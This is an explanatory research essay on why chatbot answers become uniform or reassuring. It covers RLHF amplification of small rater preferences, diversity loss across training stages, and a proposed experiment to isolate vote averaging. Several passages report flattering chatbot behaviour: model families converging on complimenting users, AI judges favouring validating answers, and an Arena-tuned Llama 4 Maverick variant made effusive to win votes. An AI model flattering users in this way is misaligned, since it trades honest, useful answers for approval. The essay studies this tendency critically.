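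Reassurance also seems to be an uncommon reason for Arena votes. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) used GPT-4o to infer why voters chose the winning answer in 18,319 comparisons. The inferred reasons included clarity in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. None of the seven most common reasons was reassurance or agreement. The closest was engagement, which includes enthusiasm, at 11%.

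These reasons are a language model's guesses. When 50 people judged why an answer had won, they selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they could select several explanations. A slight preference for reassurance could also affect many votes without being the main reason for any of them. To test the premise properly, researchers would need each person's votes on many pairs that differ only in a reassuring sentence.

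### How training amplifies small preferences

The premise about amplification has the strongest support. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces the effect to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which does two jobs at once. Written out, the quantity that training maximises is

average score + β × (average log-probability under the reference model) + β × (entropy of the new chatbot).

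The middle term keeps answers close to what the reference model would have written. The last term rewards variety, since entropy is higher when a chatbot spreads its probability over more answers. When developers lower β to give the scores more influence, they also weaken the reward for variety.

The paper proposes giving the two terms separate weights. If the weight on variety is v, the best solution becomes

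new probability ∝ old probability^(β/v) × exp(r/v).

In the example with three exclusive tones, raising v to 1 while keeping β at 0.1 would reduce the share of reassuring answers from 71% to 37%, close to the one third that the chatbot started with.

Repeated training can make a chatbot's style drift further. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for four rounds. In each round, the model wrote new answers, and either a reward model or the model's own implied scores determined the winners. GPT-4o identified the answers' most prominent features, including those of tone. With both methods, the mix of features moved away from the one produced by the initial preference training.

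Answers also grew longer, from an average of about 1,400 characters after the initial training to 1,709 with the reward model and 2,412 with the implied scores. The researchers then assigned features to each prompt in the proportions found in the original preference data and told the model to write accordingly. This kept the mix of features much steadier, and average length rose only from 1,135 to 1,187 characters. Nobody cast new votes during these rounds, so the drift didn't require new disagreement among raters.

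### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick was more effusive than an ordinary model. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison, Arena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". If pooling many people's votes made chatbots bland, a model tuned to win such votes should have been blander than an ordinary one.

Findeis and colleagues compared the Arena version's answers with those of the public version, using their measure of strength. A value of 1 means that their AI judge found more of a trait in the Arena version every time. The Arena version scored 0.97 for length, 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.95 for actively engaging with the user and 0.94 for personal pronouns. It scored −0.37 for formal language, so it was usually less formal.

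This style counts against the prediction of blandness but fits the premise about amplification. Enthusiastic answers won 59% of the Arena votes in which the two answers differed in enthusiasm. If the reference model were enthusiastic half the time and β were 0.1, a lead of that size would make the trained chatbot enthusiastic 97% of the time. Votes against enthusiasm would reduce this lead but not remove it.

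The style seems to have helped the model's ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the model fell from second place to fifth when Arena adjusted for presentation. Neowin reports that the unmodified version ranked below rivals that were months old. Neither comparison isolates the effect of enthusiasm, because Arena's style adjustment covered formatting, while sentiment had a separate adjustment, and the two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style.

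Meta may also have chosen the effusive style itself, rather than the model learning it from pooled votes. In that case, the model is evidence of what can win votes on Arena, but not of what a reward model trained on those votes would produce.

### How uniform chatbots are

Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar chatbots' answers are. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

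These figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of unrelated answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

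Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% used a weaver, while many other images appeared less often. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased variety, so models can write less typical answers when users ask for them.

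Similarity of this kind is poor evidence of blandness. A model that always compares time to a river is repetitive but not necessarily reassuring, and a chatbot that always jokes could be just as uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that variety isn't always lost and that, depending on the model and data, answers can even be more varied than the target.

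Findeis and colleagues measured tone more directly by comparing successive Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. Over about a year, the three families came to compliment users to a similar degree, but they still differed in their use of bold and italics. The convergence on compliments fits the idea of a shared pleasing style, but it could also result from companies copying one another, training on similar text or making the same design choices.

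### Raters' liking for familiar text

People may prefer conventional wording because it is easy to read and seems more trustworthy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this shared taste is a major cause of uniform answers. They model an answer's reward as

true quality + α × log(probability of the text under the base model).

The base model is a language model before any training as a chatbot, so it gives typical text a higher probability. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, in which both answers had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. The estimates with two base models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

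Putting this reward into the exact solution for RLHF, with the base model as the reference model, gives

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Suppose two answers are equally good, and the base model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α and β both at 0.5, the more typical answer's share rises to 69%. With β at 0.1 instead, it rises to 92%. This happens even if every rater has the same tastes, so the effect doesn't depend on averaging.

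The estimates of α don't translate directly into this formula because the researchers measured probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or relevance, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for better writing. Familiarity explains conventional wording better than it explains praise, because it would favour reassurance mainly where people usually offer it, as in a reply to bad news.

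### Example answers used before any reward

Chatbots can lose variety before developers use any votes. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

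| Stage | Reasoning version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety retained | 38 | 34 |

The reasoning version imitated answers from only two other models, while the instruction version learned from a wider range of sources. A third version skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the base model's variety. The reasoning and instruction versions both wrote much better stories than the base model, so some of the lost variety may have been poor writing.

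These results make averaging an unlikely explanation for most of the loss in Olmo 3. Even the preference stage doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because GPT models judged some of the pairs used for the instruction version. Training for the instruction version also started from the reasoning version's first-stage model, so the instruction version's 38% loss partly reflects that earlier training.

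Other models may lose variety at a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. It also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. Example answers could teach a model a reassuring tone in the same way. None of these studies measured reassurance after each stage.

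### Deliberate character and AI judges

Developers also choose a chatbot's manner directly. Z.ai made empathy a training aim for GLM-5, and OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within days of complaints. Such choices can produce a pleasing style even when raters agree. They can also make a chatbot eccentric. Findeis and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of models that mentioned goblins too often because of flawed personality training.

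AI judges are another possible cause. Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's votes on the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref with those of four samples of human raters. GPT-4 Turbo favoured formal language more strongly than people did (0.17 against 0.10 to 0.13), and also bold and italic text (0.21 against 0.15 to 0.17). The three newer AI judges described above preferred validating answers much more often than people did. A chatbot trained to satisfy a judge that favours both formality and validation could acquire both traits even if its developers used only that judge and averaged nothing.

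### An experiment to isolate averaging

To test averaging itself, researchers would need to keep the answers, raters and starting chatbot the same and change only how they combine the votes. No study described here has done this for tone. Researchers compared majority labels with individual votes on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but they didn't train chatbots on the resulting scores. Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models under different rules, but their groups wanted positive sentiment and concise text, which aren't opposites.

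*EvoLM* (2026) tested five methods of combining scores from the same five AI judges, including averaging and majority voting, and trained models with each. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 66.2% to 67.7%, compared with 69.3% for training with a single judge. But the judges were small language models rather than people with known tastes, and the benchmarks didn't measure tone, so the study doesn't directly test whether averaging causes a bland style.

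A better experiment would use identified raters and several versions of the same advice, such as plain, humorous, blunt and reassuring ones. Some versions would combine tones, to test whether reassurance competes with humour or bluntness. Each rater would judge many pairs, some of them more than once, so that researchers could distinguish groups with stable preferences from people choosing at random.

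The researchers would then train one chatbot on everyone's pooled votes and a separate chatbot for each camp. They would also split the raters into random groups of the same sizes as the camps and train a chatbot for each group. If the random groups' chatbots were as distinctive as the camps' chatbots, the difference from the pooled chatbot would come from using fewer votes rather than from separating opposed tastes. The researchers could train another chatbot on the average of the camps' scores to test whether the Bradley–Terry formula has any effect beyond averaging.

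Training should move all the chatbots the same distance from the reference model. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake the effect of larger score gaps, such as those from majority labels, for an effect of averaging.

People who don't know which chatbot wrote each answer would then rate its humour, bluntness and reassurance. The possible causes predict different results:

| Main cause | Chatbot trained on pooled votes | Chatbots trained on one camp's votes |
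|---|---|---|
| Averaging of opposed tastes | Loses distinctive tones | Keep their camp's favourite tone |
| Shared liking for familiar text | Becomes more conventional | Become about as conventional |
| Shared liking for reassurance | Becomes more reassuring | Become about as reassuring, unless reassurance displaces their favourite tone |
| Example answers | Is bland before training on votes | Are equally bland before training on votes |

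The researchers could test for an AI judge's own tastes by replacing the raters' votes with the judge's votes on the same pairs. They could also repeat the experiment with raters who have the same average tastes but disagree less. If averaging causes the blandness, this should shrink the gap between the pooled chatbot and the separate ones.
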